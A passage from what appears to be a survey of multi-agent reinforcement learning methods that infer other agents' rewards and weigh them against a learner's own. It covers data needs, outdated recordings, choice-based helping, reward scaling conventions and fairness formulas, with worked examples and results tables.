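3. The method draws pairs of episodes from memory and adds up the predicted rewards in each. It turns the difference into a probability that the first episode is better, using the softmax rule. If the sums are 12 and 10, the probability is 88%.
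4. It adjusts the model so that these probabilities match the actual ranking. Pairs with a large difference in score count for more.
5. Each agent trains its own policy on the predicted rewards.

In one variant, the sums in step 3 cover all five agents. In the other, each sum covers a single agent, which inherits the ranking of its group. An agent that eats the last apples in an otherwise restrained group then gets credit for the group's good result. Caftory and colleagues expect this to matter less in their game because its agents tend to behave alike.

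The agents train only on the predicted reward, which corresponds to a social weight of 1, so apples count only through the formula. A designer who wanted to add the predicted reward to a task reward would first have to choose a scale for it, because the size of the predictions doesn't show how many apples a better outcome is worth. The formula always ranks the same two episodes in the same way, so once the model ranks them correctly, it can fit the ranking even better by making all its predictions larger. The scale doesn't affect the best policy as long as the agents have no other reward.

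Agents trained with PPO on their own apples overharvested and never recovered, whatever settings the researchers tried. With either variant of the reward model, they learned to cooperate. When the goal was efficiency, the variant that sums over all agents learned to give less reward for eating an isolated apple than for eating one with four neighbours. The researchers had not given it the rule that apples need neighbours to regrow. The other variant showed no significant difference of this kind, but agents trained with it also cooperated.

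With one of the variants, equality steadily declined when efficiency was the only goal. When the goal was the product of efficiency and equality, equality ended up high, after a period in which the agents overharvested even more than before. Caftory and colleagues report that adding a second goal always improved results on that goal without lowering efficiency. They ran each condition five times in this one game and describe the method as a proof of concept. They did not compare it with agents that receive the group's total reward, an obvious alternative when efficiency is the goal.

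The method also still requires the agents' rewards to be known. The agents never see one another's rewards, but the formulas for efficiency, equality and sustainability use all of them. In this game that means counting apples. With people, somebody would have to measure or judge how well each person did. Caftory and colleagues expect human judgments to be noisy and inconsistent, and have not tested the method with such judgments.

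### Copying a bad standard

A learner that adopts a group's standards will adopt bad ones too. Vinitsky and colleagues observed a mild case in Allelopathic Harvest, where some groups settled on blue berries, which no agent prefers. Their method amplifies whatever pattern of punishment arises early in training.

A rough calculation shows why such a standard can last. Suppose berries grow in proportion to their colour's share and all agents eat equally. In an all-red field, a berry is worth 2 to half the agents and 1 to the rest, or 1.5 on average. In an all-blue field, it is worth 1 to everyone. If the three colours are equally common, a berry is worth 4/3 on average, but only a third as many grow, so the field yields about 0.44 for every 1 that an all-blue field yields. Blue is a worse standard than red but much better than none, and anyone who starts planting red makes things worse at first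 and also gets zapped.

Vinitsky and colleagues present this arbitrariness as a realistic feature of social norms and note that real norms can also discriminate against groups of people. Their method cannot reject such a norm. In the room with the hats, their agents would gain reward for punishing anyone who opens the door to someone in a green hat, so they would help to keep the rule in place. The task reward offers some protection when an agent has enough to gain from breaking the rule, but the agent at the lever gains nothing from opening the door and is penalised for it.

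Noothigattu and colleagues' method makes a bad standard easier to notice, because people can read the inferred weights and see when the constraint policy takes over. They can also lower the social weight, but in the Pac-Man experiment this had a nearly all-or-nothing effect, and if a group had one good rule and one bad one, a lower weight would weaken both. Noothigattu and colleagues note that real demonstrators will follow different versions of a rule, and suggest keeping their recordings separate. This would at least prevent both majority and minority versions from being lost in an average.

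Oliveira and colleagues also suggest that the people running a system regularly check its reward weights as it keeps learning. This requires weights on events that people can understand, and someone to decide which values are unacceptable. The method itself adapts to a group that shares little just as it would to any other culture.

Caftory and colleagues set the standard with a formula that people can read, criticise and replace, instead of copying the group. To change the goal, they only have to change the formula and retrain the reward model. But whoever picks the formula has a lot of power. Caftory and colleagues warn that others could misuse such methods to manipulate populations, for example on social media, where algorithms already steer people's behaviour to maximise engagement. They also doubt that a fixed score is enough when people disagree about the goal.

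We can check a learned standard by how it affects the people living under it. *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* (2024) assesses simulated societies by their inequality and by how well their worst-off member does, following the philosopher John Rawls's argument that those who benefit least should have priority. The rule about hats would do badly on both measures.

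Such a check requires estimating each member's welfare, using the methods of the earlier sections. The recordings that teach a learner the rule about hats may also show those in green hats waiting at the door and trying to slip through behind others. The learner could use IRL to infer from this that they want to get in. None of the four methods uses the behaviour of those whom a standard disadvantages to decide whether to follow that standard.

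## What has to be observed before training, and how much of it?

A learner must see agents in green hats at the door before it can infer that they want to get in. How much it must see, and whether it must see it before training starts, depends on the method.

Most IRL methods use a fixed set of demonstrations collected before training. Abdulhai, Jaques and Levine (2022), in *Basis for Intentions*, try to learn from only a few demonstrations. Ueki and Takadama (2024), in *Multi-Agent Archive-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Improving Suboptimal Experts*, start from demonstrators who interfere with each other.

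Other learners gather their observations while they train. The sympathetic learner of Senadeera and colleagues, for example, keeps revising its estimate of the observed agent's rewards as it plays alongside that agent. These estimates stay current, but the early ones are based on very little evidence.

Some learners never collect evidence about other agents' preferences. Mohamed and colleagues' agents see what the others observe and do, but judge it by a model of their own reward. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, train a learner to give the other agent more options, without inferring a reward.

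| Method | What the learner must see | When | Amount used in experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | States and actions of all agents | Before training | 200 episodes of 50 steps |
| Villin and Dimitrakakis | The same, in several groups | Before training | 200 recordings of 1,000 steps |
| Abdulhai and colleagues | States and actions of one agent | After practice on other tasks | Fewer than 100 trajectories |
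| Ueki and Takadama | States and actions of each agent, and scores for cooperation | Before training (scores during it) | 1,000 pairs of state and action |
| Noothigattu and colleagues | States and actions of players who follow a rule | Before training | 100 games |
| Senadeera and colleagues | States and actions of the observed agent | During training | Whatever happens while the learner trains |
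| Mao and colleagues | States and actions of the observed agent | During training | New recordings in every round, for 50 rounds in one game |
| Vinitsky and colleagues | What agents saw when they could punish, and whether they did | During training | The first 50 million steps |
| Caftory and colleagues | Agents' observations and actions, and a score for each episode | During training | A memory of up to 5,000 scored episodes |
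| Mohamed and colleagues | Other agents' observations and actions | During training | 5 million steps |
| Franzmeyer and colleagues | How the other agent moves from state to state | During training | 300,000 steps in small grids |

These are the amounts researchers used, and less might have been enough. Simulated agents also produce data faster than people do. A person who made one move per second would need about 58 days to make 5 million moves.

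### How many recordings are enough?

The sample size that Freihaut and Ramponi derived covers any game with finitely many states and actions. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it is

γ² R² × S × |A₁| × … × |Aₙ| / ((1 − γ)⁴ ε²)

where R is the largest possible reward, S is the number of states, |Aᵢ| is the number of actions agent i has, and ε is the largest acceptable Nash imitation gap (what an agent could still gain by deviating).

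In a game with 100 states, two agents with five actions each, rewards of up to 1 and a γ of 0.9, the highest possible return is 10. If ε is a tenth of that, the formula gives about 20 million samples. With a γ of 0.99, the highest return is 100, and keeping ε at a tenth of it takes about 2.5 billion samples.

Far less data can be enough in practice. The random games of Villin and Dimitrakakis had 64,000 combinations of state and joint action. The recordings were split among four groups, so each group had 50,000 steps, fewer than one per combination, yet the estimates of altruism were accurate. It helps that intrinsic rewards in their model do not depend on the other agents' actions, so one observation is informative about many combinations. The formula covers the worst case and makes no such assumption, but it requires the observer to sample at will, which is impossible when watching people.

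*Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) studies competitive games in which agents get a bonus for entropy, and shows that the number of samples needed also depends on the features used to describe the game. If some features are nearly redundant, errors grow and the observer needs more data. For example, if every route to the door leads past an apple tree, it takes many observations to find out which of the two attracts an agent.

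Both results concern the *set* of rewards that fit the behaviour. More data brings the estimated set closer to the true set, but does not identify which reward in it is the agent's.

Methods also differ in how much data they need. In *Scalable Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Actor-Attention-Critic*, Jeon, Barde and colleagues (2020) call the adversarial method of Yu and colleagues sample-inefficient. Haynam and colleagues present their method as a sample-efficient alternative.

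### Practising first, then watching

An observer needs fewer recordings if it already knows which goals are plausible. Abdulhai and colleagues give the example of a person walking towards a wall. Onlookers will guess that the person wants to turn off the light, not to be at that particular spot.

The method BASIS lets the learner acquire such knowledge through practice. The learner first trains on several tasks in the same environment, each with a different known reward. It learns a list of features φ that all the tasks share and a list of weights w for each task, so that the reward is φ · w (each feature times its weight, added up). It also learns *successor features* ψ(s, a), the discounted sum of each feature it can expect after taking action a in state s. The Q-function is then ψ · w. When the learner watches a new agent, it starts with the ψ it already has and random weights, and adjusts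 both until the softmax rule predicts the agent's actions.

Suppose the features are going through a door and eating an apple, and an agent stands one step away from each. With a γ of 0.9, a step towards the door has successor features of 0.9 for the door and 0 for the apple, and a step towards the apple has the reverse. If the agent chooses the door 88% of the time and η is 1, the two Q-values differ by 2. The door's weight must then be 2/0.9 ≈ 2.2 higher than the apple's. The observer has to estimate only these two weights instead of a reward for every situation.

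Abdulhai and colleagues tested BASIS in a grid world and in simulated motorway and roundabout traffic. It inferred rewards accurately from fewer than 100 trajectories, and in the best case was ten times as accurate as methods trained on earlier IRL problems. Each experiment had only one demonstrator, and none used the inferred reward to make a learner less selfish.

The practice also requires a simulator and a suitable set of tasks. BASIS learns the features φ only during practice, so demonstrations cannot add a feature that was missing from the practice tasks.

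### Events that never occur

A learner cannot infer the value of anything that never happens in the recordings. Skilled agents can therefore be poor sources, because they go straight for what they like best.

In an experiment in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a simulated human steers a robot around a grid where some places are more rewarding than others. Halfway through, the robot is moved to a random place and has to continue on its own. If the human steers as an expert would, going straight to the most rewarding place and staying there, the robot learns little about the rest of the grid. When the human instead chooses a route to teach, the robot infers a reward much closer to the true one.

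Other agents usually have no reason to teach, and may not know that a learner is watching. A learner that can act may be able to cause events that are missing from its observations. Kleine Büning and colleagues proved that ideal conditions for inferring a partner's reward exist in their interactive setting. A learner that has only recordings must rely on assumptions, such as the rule of thumb in Klein's thesis for actions that nobody took.

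### Selfish and mistaken demonstrators

A learner can sometimes work out what demonstrators want even when they behave selfishly. Villin and Dimitrakakis built a helpful partner from recordings of antisocial cooks by observing them in several groups. Selfish behaviour is a bigger problem for methods that treat the recordings as examples of how agents should behave together.

Ueki and Takadama studied two agents that start in the top corners of a maze and have to reach the opposite bottom corners, so their paths cross. Each agent gets 100 for arriving, loses 100 for a collision, and pays a penalty that depends on its distance from the goal. The researchers trained each expert alone, so neither had another agent to avoid. When they put the two experts together, the experts collided 3.0 times on average.

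Their remedy adds an archive to the method of Yu and colleagues. While the new policies train, one formula scores each run for how well the agent reaches its own goal, and another scores it for cooperation, such as avoiding collisions. The best runs go into the archive and gradually take the place of the original demonstrations. Over 30 seeds, this gave the following results:

| Policies | Collisions | Average return per agent |
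|---|---|---|
| Original experts | 3.0 | −220 |
| Method of Yu and colleagues | 1.3 | −43 |
| With the archive | 0.7 | 12 |

The agents' true rewards included a penalty for collisions, but the behaviour of experts trained alone could not reveal it. Somebody had to write the formula for cooperation that supplied this missing information. Ueki and Takadama warn that a wrong formula could make the archived behaviour worse. A designer who can already describe good cooperation also has less need to infer it. *Cooperative multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning based on selfish expert and its behavior archives*, which Villin and Dimitrakakis cite, likewise combines selfish experts with an archive.

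Recordings of people contain mistakes as well as selfishness. Bergerson (2021), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argues that methods must allow for suboptimal reasoning and behaviour to describe real groups. An archive of recordings helps with this only if someone can tell which runs were mistakes.

### The learner changes what the others do

Even complete recordings of sensible agents can become outdated once the learner starts to act. Suppose the walker from the earlier examples is in an orchard and cannot see the door. It repeatedly chooses between picking an apple, worth 1, and going to the door, worth 10 if the door is open. In the recordings, whoever was at the lever opened the door one time in twenty. Going to the door was therefore worth 0.5 on average, and a walker with an η of 1 went there 38% of the time.

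A learner now takes over the lever and considers always opening the door, at a cost of 1 each time. If it assumes that the walker will keep coming 38% of the time, it expects the walker to gain 3.8, and it needs a social weight above 0.21 to open the door. But a walker that learned that the door was always open would come almost every time and gain about 9.3 more than if the door were always shut, so the true threshold is about 0.10.

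A learner with a weight of 0.15 therefore keeps the door shut when it should be open. The walker then comes even less often, about 27% of the time, so any new recordings seem to confirm that it has little interest in the door.

Inferring the walker's reward and predicting its new behaviour from it would avoid the mistake, but the observer has to know how often the door was open in the recordings. If it assumes the door was open half the time, the same 38% implies that going through is worth only 1. Franzmeyer and colleagues left IRL out of their comparisons partly because of this dependence. Researchers would already need a good helper to demonstrate how an agent acts beside one.

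Outdated estimates can still be useful. In *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2019), an agent learns from another agent's behaviour to estimate how much an action helps or harms others, then applies the estimate to its own actions. The estimate may be inaccurate where the two behave differently. The agents still often ended up cooperating, probably because some actions help or harm others almost regardless of what anyone does next.

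The more thorough remedy is to keep collecting data. In Mao and colleagues' interactive method, the learner makes new recordings after every change to its policy, but does not need to finish inferring the reward each time. In the version for which they proved convergence, the learner adjusts its reward estimate only once or twice per round in the first 256 rounds.

One baseline used recordings made while the learner still had its initial, random reward. The table compares this baseline with the interactive method at a simulated crossing, where a robot has to let a person pass, and in the game where two agents hide a target from an adversary.

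| Return | Both true rewards known | Interactive method | Outdated recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot at the crossing | −20.2 | −21.1 | −101.5 |
| Person at the crossing | −13.0 | −13.2 | −41.4 |
| Agents hiding the target | 5.0 | 4.8 | 13.1 |
| Adversary looking for it | −18.9 | −19.5 | −22.2 |

The 13.1 is a sign of failure, although it looks like a success, because Mao and colleagues computed both sides' policies from the inferred rewards, so the agents were playing against an adversary that pursued the wrong goal. The figures for the person at the crossing also describe a simulated person who follows the inferred reward. The baseline's recordings showed both a learner with the wrong reward and an outdated response to it, so the gap probably overstates the harm done by outdated data alone.

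Collecting data during training has a drawback. At the crossing, collisions became more frequent before they became rarer, because both sides learned to head for their goals before they learned to avoid each other. Such collisions are harmless in a simulation. The method also requires the learner to observe the full state, which Mao and colleagues name as its main limitation.

### Giving others more options

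Franzmeyer and colleagues train the learner to give another agent more options, so they don't need to infer that agent's reward. They cite a theorem by Turner and colleagues that, in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions lead an optimal agent to keep its options open. Having more options is therefore likely to help the other agent, whatever its goal.

An agent's *choice* can be measured in three ways. *Discrete choice* is the number of different states the agent might be in after n steps. *Entropic choice* also accounts for how probable each state is, and is highest when all are equally likely. *Immediate choice* is the entropy of the agent's next action. The learner estimates these measures from how the other agent moves, and trains on the result instead of an inferred reward.

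In one test, only the learner could hold a door open, and the other agent needed to get through to reach an apple. In another, the apple lay at the end of a narrow corridor, and the learner only had to stay out of the way. The learner succeeded in both tests when it looked 12 steps ahead and gave later choice enough weight. When it looked only a short way ahead but gave later choice a high weight, it blocked the corridor entrance, because an agent in a dead end has few options. An earlier method, Assistance via Empowerment, was even more sensitive to how far ahead it looked. It succeeded in both tests at only one horizon between 1 and 12 steps, which was 2 steps.

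The approach also worked in larger games. In one, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to eat it. The other agent earned about as much with a learner trained to maximise that agent's choice as with one trained on its true reward. In a game of tag, three learners trained to maximise an agent's choice protected it from its pursuers better than learners trained on its reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest that this is because choice changes at every step, while the true reward gives hardly any signal until the agent is caught. In both games, however, they calculated choice directly from the other agent's policy. A learner outside a simulation would have to estimate it from observations.

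In another test, which did not involve movement, the learner distributed three kinds of resources to two consumers, each of whom used only two. With random distribution, 34% of the consumers' attempts to use a resource failed. The failure rate fell to about 8% both when the learner knew the consumers' rewards and when it maximised their choice.

More choice helps most when an agent is confined and would use almost any extra freedom, but it can mislead the learner when the agent strongly prefers one option. Suppose an agent in front of a shut door has three equally good ways to pass the time, so the entropy of its next action is ln 3 ≈ 1.10. If the door opens, going through is worth 10 and ends the episode, while each way of passing the time is worth 9. An agent with an η of 5 goes through 98% of the time, and the entropy falls to about 0.12. Because the agent's strong preference for going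 through lowers the entropy, a learner that maximises immediate choice would keep the door shut.

Discrete choice would rise from three possible next states to four in this example, but the measure counts worthless options as much as valuable ones. A learner that maximises it would open a door even when the agent behind it wants to be left alone.

None of these learners had a task of its own that competed with helping. A learner with such a task would have to decide how much of its task reward to sacrifice for another agent's extra option, and the number of states that agent can reach does not measure how much it values them.

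## How much weight should the inferred reward get?

The social weight w determines how strongly an inferred reward affects what the learner does. As an example, the table shows the payoffs in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier and the combined reward of a learner that knows the other player's true rewards.

| Other player | Learner | Learner's reward | Other's reward | Combined reward |
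|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects | Cooperates | 0 | 5 | 5w |
| Defects | Defects | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Cooperates | Defects | 5 | 0 | 5 − 5w |

The two thresholds mentioned earlier follow from the last column. Cooperating is the better reply to a defector when w exceeds 0.2 (5w > 1), and to a cooperator when w exceeds 0.4 (3 > 5 − 5w).

With a weight between 0.2 and 0.4, the learner cooperates with defectors and exploits cooperators, the opposite of what most people would consider fair. It does this because cooperating with a defector means giving up less reward (1 instead of 2) and brings the other player more (4 instead of 3). If two learners both have a weight of 0.3, the only stable outcomes in which neither chooses at random are those where one cooperates and the other defects. Their total reward is then 5, all of which goes to the defector, compared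 with a total of 2 for two selfish players.

### Weight and scale

Suppose the learner's estimates of the other player's rewards are all half as large as they should be, a kind of error that IRL often cannot rule out. Cooperating with a defector is then worth 2.5w, and defecting is worth (1 − w) + 0.5w, so the threshold rises from 0.2 to 1/3. Cooperating with a cooperator is worth 3 − 1.5w, and defecting is worth 5 − 5w, so the threshold rises from 0.4 to 4/7.

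In general, if the learner loses c by cooperating, the other agent gains g, and the estimates are k times the true rewards, the threshold is c / (c + kg). The learner's behaviour depends only on the product λk, where λ = w / (1 − w) is the altruism level, so doubling λ has the same effect as doubling every inferred reward. If a designer sets w to 1/2 to count both players equally, but the estimates are half the true rewards, the learner behaves as if w were 1/3 and exploits cooperators.

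In a simulation, a designer can get around this by raising w until the learner behaves well, without knowing k. But that weight is only right for the current reward estimate. If the learner keeps revising its estimate during training, the effective weight may change too. And if it observes several agents and misjudges the scale of each one's rewards differently, no single weight can correct all the errors.

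Better data would not fully solve the problem, because it is unclear what it means for two agents' rewards to be on the same scale. Multiplying a selfish learner's task reward by 10 leaves its best policy unchanged, so we can't tell from the size of the numbers how much anything matters to it, and comparing its rewards with another agent's requires a convention.

### Conventions for comparing rewards

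By convention, Senadeera and colleagues give both agents' reward weights the same total size. Mohamed and colleagues instead have each agent standardise its own scores and those for each other agent, so that they all vary equally over time. The agent then adds them together in the policy update. As a result, small changes for an agent whose situation hardly varies count as much as large changes for one whose situation varies widely.

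*Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) measures each agent's reward against that agent's own range. It explains why with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one prisoner, B, has a previous conviction that adds five years to any sentence. The last column shows each prisoner's outcome on a scale from 0 (their own worst) to 1 (their own best).

| What they do | Years for A | Years for B | Gap in years | Rescaled outcomes, A and B |
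|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1 | 6 | 5 | 0.67 and 0.67 |
| Only B defects | 3 | 5 | 2 | 0 and 1 |
| Only A defects | 0 | 8 | 8 | 1 and 0 |
| Both defect | 2 | 7 | 5 | 0.33 and 0.33 |

If A cooperates, B can narrow the gap from 5 years to 2 by defecting, so inequity aversion based on the raw numbers gives B an extra reason to defect. After rescaling, there is no gap when both cooperate, and B would create one by defecting.

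In longer games, Demir and colleagues keep a running total of each agent's rewards, with older rewards counting less, and rescale it by the highest and lowest totals the agent has had so far. They report that cooperation emerged faster than with existing methods in games where the agents differ. A drawback is that a change of 1 for an agent whose total has stayed between 0 and 1 counts as much as a change of 10 for an agent whose total has ranged between 0 and 10. The first agent may care less about its rewards, or it may never have had the chance to earn more.

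B's extra five years don't change which actions maximise a plain weighted sum, because B serves them whatever either prisoner does. In other cases, a constant can change the result.

### When a constant error matters

Suppose a learner loses 1 per step and earns 10 for finishing its task, which ends the episode. It can take a four-step detour to open a door for another agent, which then gains 10. With w = 1/2 and no discounting, the detour raises the combined reward by 4 × (−0.5) + 0.5 × 10 = 3, so the learner takes it.

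A constant error in the inferred reward can change what the learner does, even when the learner is right about how much the other agent values the door. If the inferred reward is too low by 3 on every step, each step gives the learner −2 instead of −0.5. The detour is then worth −8 + 5 = −3, and the learner skips it to finish sooner. If the inferred reward is too high by 3, each step is worth +1, and the learner puts off finishing for as long as it can.

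If every episode lasted 100 steps, these errors would add −150 or +150 to every policy's total and wouldn't change the learner's choice. Fixing the length of episodes removes the problem in training, but many real tasks end when someone finishes them. Another option is to assume that the inferred reward is 0 on any step where nothing happens. This sets the constant, but the assumption may be wrong.

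### A weight chosen by the designer

The simplest way to set the weight is for the designer to pick a number. In *Be Considerate*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) do this with "caring coefficients", α₁ for the learner's own reward and α₂ for the others'. If α₁ is 1 and there is one other agent, α₂ is the altruism level λ.

In the basic version, the learner acts first and the others act after it has finished. At the end of its run, the learner receives an additional reward:

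γ × α₂ × Σ P(V) · V(final state)

Each value function V gives the return an agent can expect from the state in which the learner leaves the world, and P(V) is the probability of that function. The functions can represent different agents or competing guesses about one agent, so the learner doesn't need to know who will come after it. When the agents act at the same time, the learner instead uses probabilities over reward functions and adds the expected reward at every step.

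Alamdari and colleagues assume the learner already has these probabilities. They suggest it could get them from watching the environment, from simulations or from crowdsourcing, but they test none of these methods. Bayesian IRL would be a natural source, since it returns a probability for each candidate reward.

In one experiment, two agents each have to build a box in a factory that has only one key. Every step carries a penalty of 1. The other agent follows a fixed policy and receives a further penalty of 100 if it cannot get the key.

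| Altruism level λ | Social weight w | What the learner does | Learner's return | Other's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | Below 1/91 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| 1/90 to 1 | 1/91 to 1/2 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Above 1/2 | Lets the other agent use the key first | −33 | −25 |

Returning the key lowers the learner's reward by 1 and raises the other agent's by 90, which explains the first threshold. Letting the other agent go first lowers the learner's reward by 8 and raises the other agent's by the same amount, so the second threshold is at equal weights. A learner with a λ of 0.1 would behave the same way even if its inferred rewards were nine times too small or nearly ten times too large. The margin for error is much smaller in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a learner with equal weights stops cooperating with cooperators if its inferred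 rewards are more than a third too small. The exact weight therefore matters little when helping lowers the learner's reward far less than it raises the other agent's, and a lot when the two amounts are similar.

Very high weights led to wasteful behaviour. In a version where one agent acts after the other, the first agent carried extra materials to the factory for the second, which could have fetched them at least as efficiently itself.

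Adding the others' value only at the end creates another problem with episode length. If the others can expect negative returns, the learner can avoid the penalty by never finishing. With a γ of 0.9, a learner that loses 1 per step loses only 10 in total by waiting forever, so it will wait rather than accept a final penalty of more than 10. Alamdari and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if there is no discounting, the learner loses some reward on every step, and it can finish from any state. The losses from waiting forever then exceed any final penalty.

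They also consider replacing the average over value functions with the worst case. In an illustration where the learner can leave a doll for other agents to play with, the average leads it to put the doll close to most of them, while the worst case leads it to minimise the distance for the agent furthest away. The worst-case version is meant to avoid rare disasters, but the worst possibility determines the result however small its probability, as long as it is above 0. Suppose a learner is 95% sure that an agent values an open door at 10, and thinks there is a 5% chance that the agent values it at −10. The average is 9, but the worst case is −10. Since observers can rarely rule out the opposite preference, a worst-case learner might never open doors for other agents.

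### The smallest weight that makes cooperation stable

A designer can calculate how much weight a game requires instead of picking a number. In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) consider a contract under which every player keeps the same share of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others. They define the *symmetrical self-interest level*, s*, as the largest share players can keep for cooperation to be their best response whatever the others do.

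With two players, a player that keeps a share s receives s times its own reward plus 1 − s times the other's, which is the combined reward with w = 1 − s. In the game with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperation has to be the better reply to both defectors and cooperators, so w must exceed the higher threshold of 0.4, and s* is 0.6. With the payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0 that Willis and colleagues use, s* is 3/4.

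A contract uses the same formula as altruism, but the players really hand over reward, so a selfish player has a reason to sign if the others' cooperation brings it more than it gives away. The contract needs a way to be enforced and a currency that everyone values equally. Multiplying all players' rewards by the same factor leaves s* unchanged, but halving only one player's reward changes it, so the scale problem remains when the rewards are estimates.

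Whom the players share with also matters. Willis and colleagues compare two three-player games in which defecting earns a player 1 and cooperating gives others a total of 3. If the 3 is split equally between the other two players, each player can keep at most 3/5 of its reward. If the players form a circle and the 3 goes only to the next player, each can keep 3/4 if it gives the remaining 1/4 to the player that helps it. This suggests that a learner that trains on inferred rewards should put weight on the agents its actions affect, instead of spreading the weight evenly.

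These calculations work for games small enough to write out as a table. For larger games, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, estimate s* by training. They start with selfishly trained policies, gradually increase the share of reward that agents exchange, and look for the point at which the group's total reward is near its maximum. Starting from selfish policies makes the test harder, because the agents have to unlearn behaviour that used to earn them reward. In one game with seven agents, the group's average total was 295 when agents kept 33% of their own reward and 540 when they kept 29%, with no further improvement when they kept less. At 29%, each agent counts every other agent's reward 0.4 times as much as its own.

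Agents can also adjust the mixture themselves while they learn. In *D3C* (Gemp, McKee and colleagues, 2020), they do so to reduce the *price of anarchy*, which is the group's total under perfect coordination divided by its total when self-interested agents reach an equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the totals are 6 and 2, so the ratio is 3. If both players have a weight of 0.3, the equilibrium total is 5 and the ratio falls to 1.2. Above a weight of 0.4, the ratio is 1, so selfishness no longer causes any loss.

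Calculating the true price of anarchy would take too much computation during training, so the agents estimate an upper limit on it and change their mixture to lower that limit. Gemp and colleagues report better outcomes for each agent and for the group in several dilemmas, including a Prisoner's Dilemma and a traffic network. If the agents had to rely on inferred rewards, they would be reducing an estimated loss, and errors in the scale of those rewards could change which outcome looks best for the group.

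### A separate weight for each partner

A single weight treats all other agents alike. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (Kong, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduces LASE, a method in which each agent works out a separate weight for every partner at every step. The weight is the share of its own reward that the agent gives to that partner. LASE doesn't estimate what the partner wants, but its weights could be used with inferred rewards.

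The weight depends on how much the partner's latest action helped the agent:

weight = (value of what happened − value expected from the partner) / ((N − 1) × (best value − worst value))

All the values are the agent's own. To calculate the expected value, the agent predicts how likely the partner was to take each possible action, and averages the value over these actions while keeping everyone else's actions fixed. The best and worst values are those of the partner's most and least helpful actions. If the result is negative, the weight is 0.

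The agent makes its predictions by taking the partner's perspective. One network turns the agent's observation into a guess at what the partner sees, and another predicts what the agent would do if it saw that. The first network trains on nearly the same loss as the Imagination Network in EMOTE.

Suppose one agent gains 10 if a second agent pulls a lever and 0 if it does not. If the first agent expected the second to pull with a probability of 0.2, the expected value is 2 and the weight is (10 − 2)/10 = 0.8. If it expected a pull with a probability of 0.9, the weight is only 0.1. Kong and colleagues compare this to people being especially pleased when someone they thought unkind helps them.

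But the formula also gives very little weight to reliable partners. If a partner helps with probability p and the predictions are accurate, its average weight is p(1 − p), which is highest for a partner that helps half the time and 0 for one that always helps. This may be why two LASE agents in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma ended up cooperating about 93% of the time rather than always.

Taking the partner's perspective also made little difference to the results. When Kong and colleagues replaced the predictions with the assumption that partners choose at random, the agents learned slightly more slowly and did slightly worse. They also gave away more. In Clean Up, for example, the average weight was 0.46 instead of 0.35. Under this assumption, a partner that always helps still receives a share.

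### Outcomes that no weight can reach

Choosing the right weight is not always enough. Suppose a learner's only policies are to keep everything, share, or give everything away.

| Policy | Own return | Other's return | Combined, w = 0.3 | Combined, w = 0.5 | Combined, w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 10 | 0 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Share | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Give | 0 | 10 | 3 | 5 | 7 |

Sharing beats keeping only if w is above 0.6, and beats giving only if w is below 0.4, so no weight makes sharing the best policy. Yet neither keeping nor giving is better than sharing for both agents. This is a known basic limit of weighted sums in multi-objective reinforcement learning, where an agent has several goals at once.

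The learner could also alternate between keeping and giving, so that each agent gets 5 on average. This is better for both than sharing, as long as sometimes getting nothing doesn't badly harm either of them. But a weighted sum gives the learner no reason to alternate. At a weight of 1/2, keeping, giving and any mixture of the two score the same, and at any other weight the learner either always keeps or always gives.

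One alternative is a formula that isn't a plain sum. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, use one from economics:

U = ((1 − w) × own return^ρ + w × other's return^ρ)^(1/ρ)

With a *fairness coefficient* ρ of 1, this is the usual weighted sum. Lower values favour equal returns, and as ρ becomes very negative, only the smaller return counts. In the example, with equal weights and a ρ of 0.5, keeping and giving are each worth 2.5 and sharing is worth 4, so the learner shares.

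Wei and colleagues tested the formula with two agents in a version of Clean Up where cleaning fails half the time. They chose a w of 0.7 and a ρ of 0.2 after trying different settings. Both agents did substantial cleaning in 9 of 10 runs. When the agents instead trained on the average of their rewards, one cleaned and the other ate in all 10 runs, and their total reward was about 40% lower. In further tests, a lower ρ made the agents divide the apples and the work more equally. A higher w made them clean more, but at very high weights both equality and the sharing of work fell sharply. The agents used each other's true returns, so the experiment does not show how well the formula works when there are errors in the inferred rewards.

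The formula's sensitivity to errors depends on ρ. As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes own^(1 − w) × other^w. The scale of the inferred returns then no longer affects the learner's choice, because halving them all multiplies the value of every policy by the same factor. But a constant error can now change the choice even when episodes have a fixed length. With equal weights and correct returns, the product is 0 for keeping and 4 for sharing. If the learner overestimates the other's returns by 5, keeping is worth √(10 × 5) ≈ 7.1 and sharing only √(4 × 9) = 6, so the learner keeps everything.

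A designer can also replace the weight with a limit. In the example, a learner that maximises its own return while leaving the other agent at least 3 would share. If the limit is that the other agent must not end up worse off than before, the learner only needs to know whether that agent's situation has improved or worsened, so the scale of the inferred values doesn't matter, and neither does a constant added to all of them. But such a learner never has a reason to open the door, and it must not cause even a tiny loss in exchange for a huge gain.

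Alamdari and colleagues propose a softer version, which penalises the learner for making others worse off than they were at the start but doesn't reward it for making them better off. This version still needs a weight to set how much harm a gain in task reward can justify.

### Partners that exploit or mislead the learner

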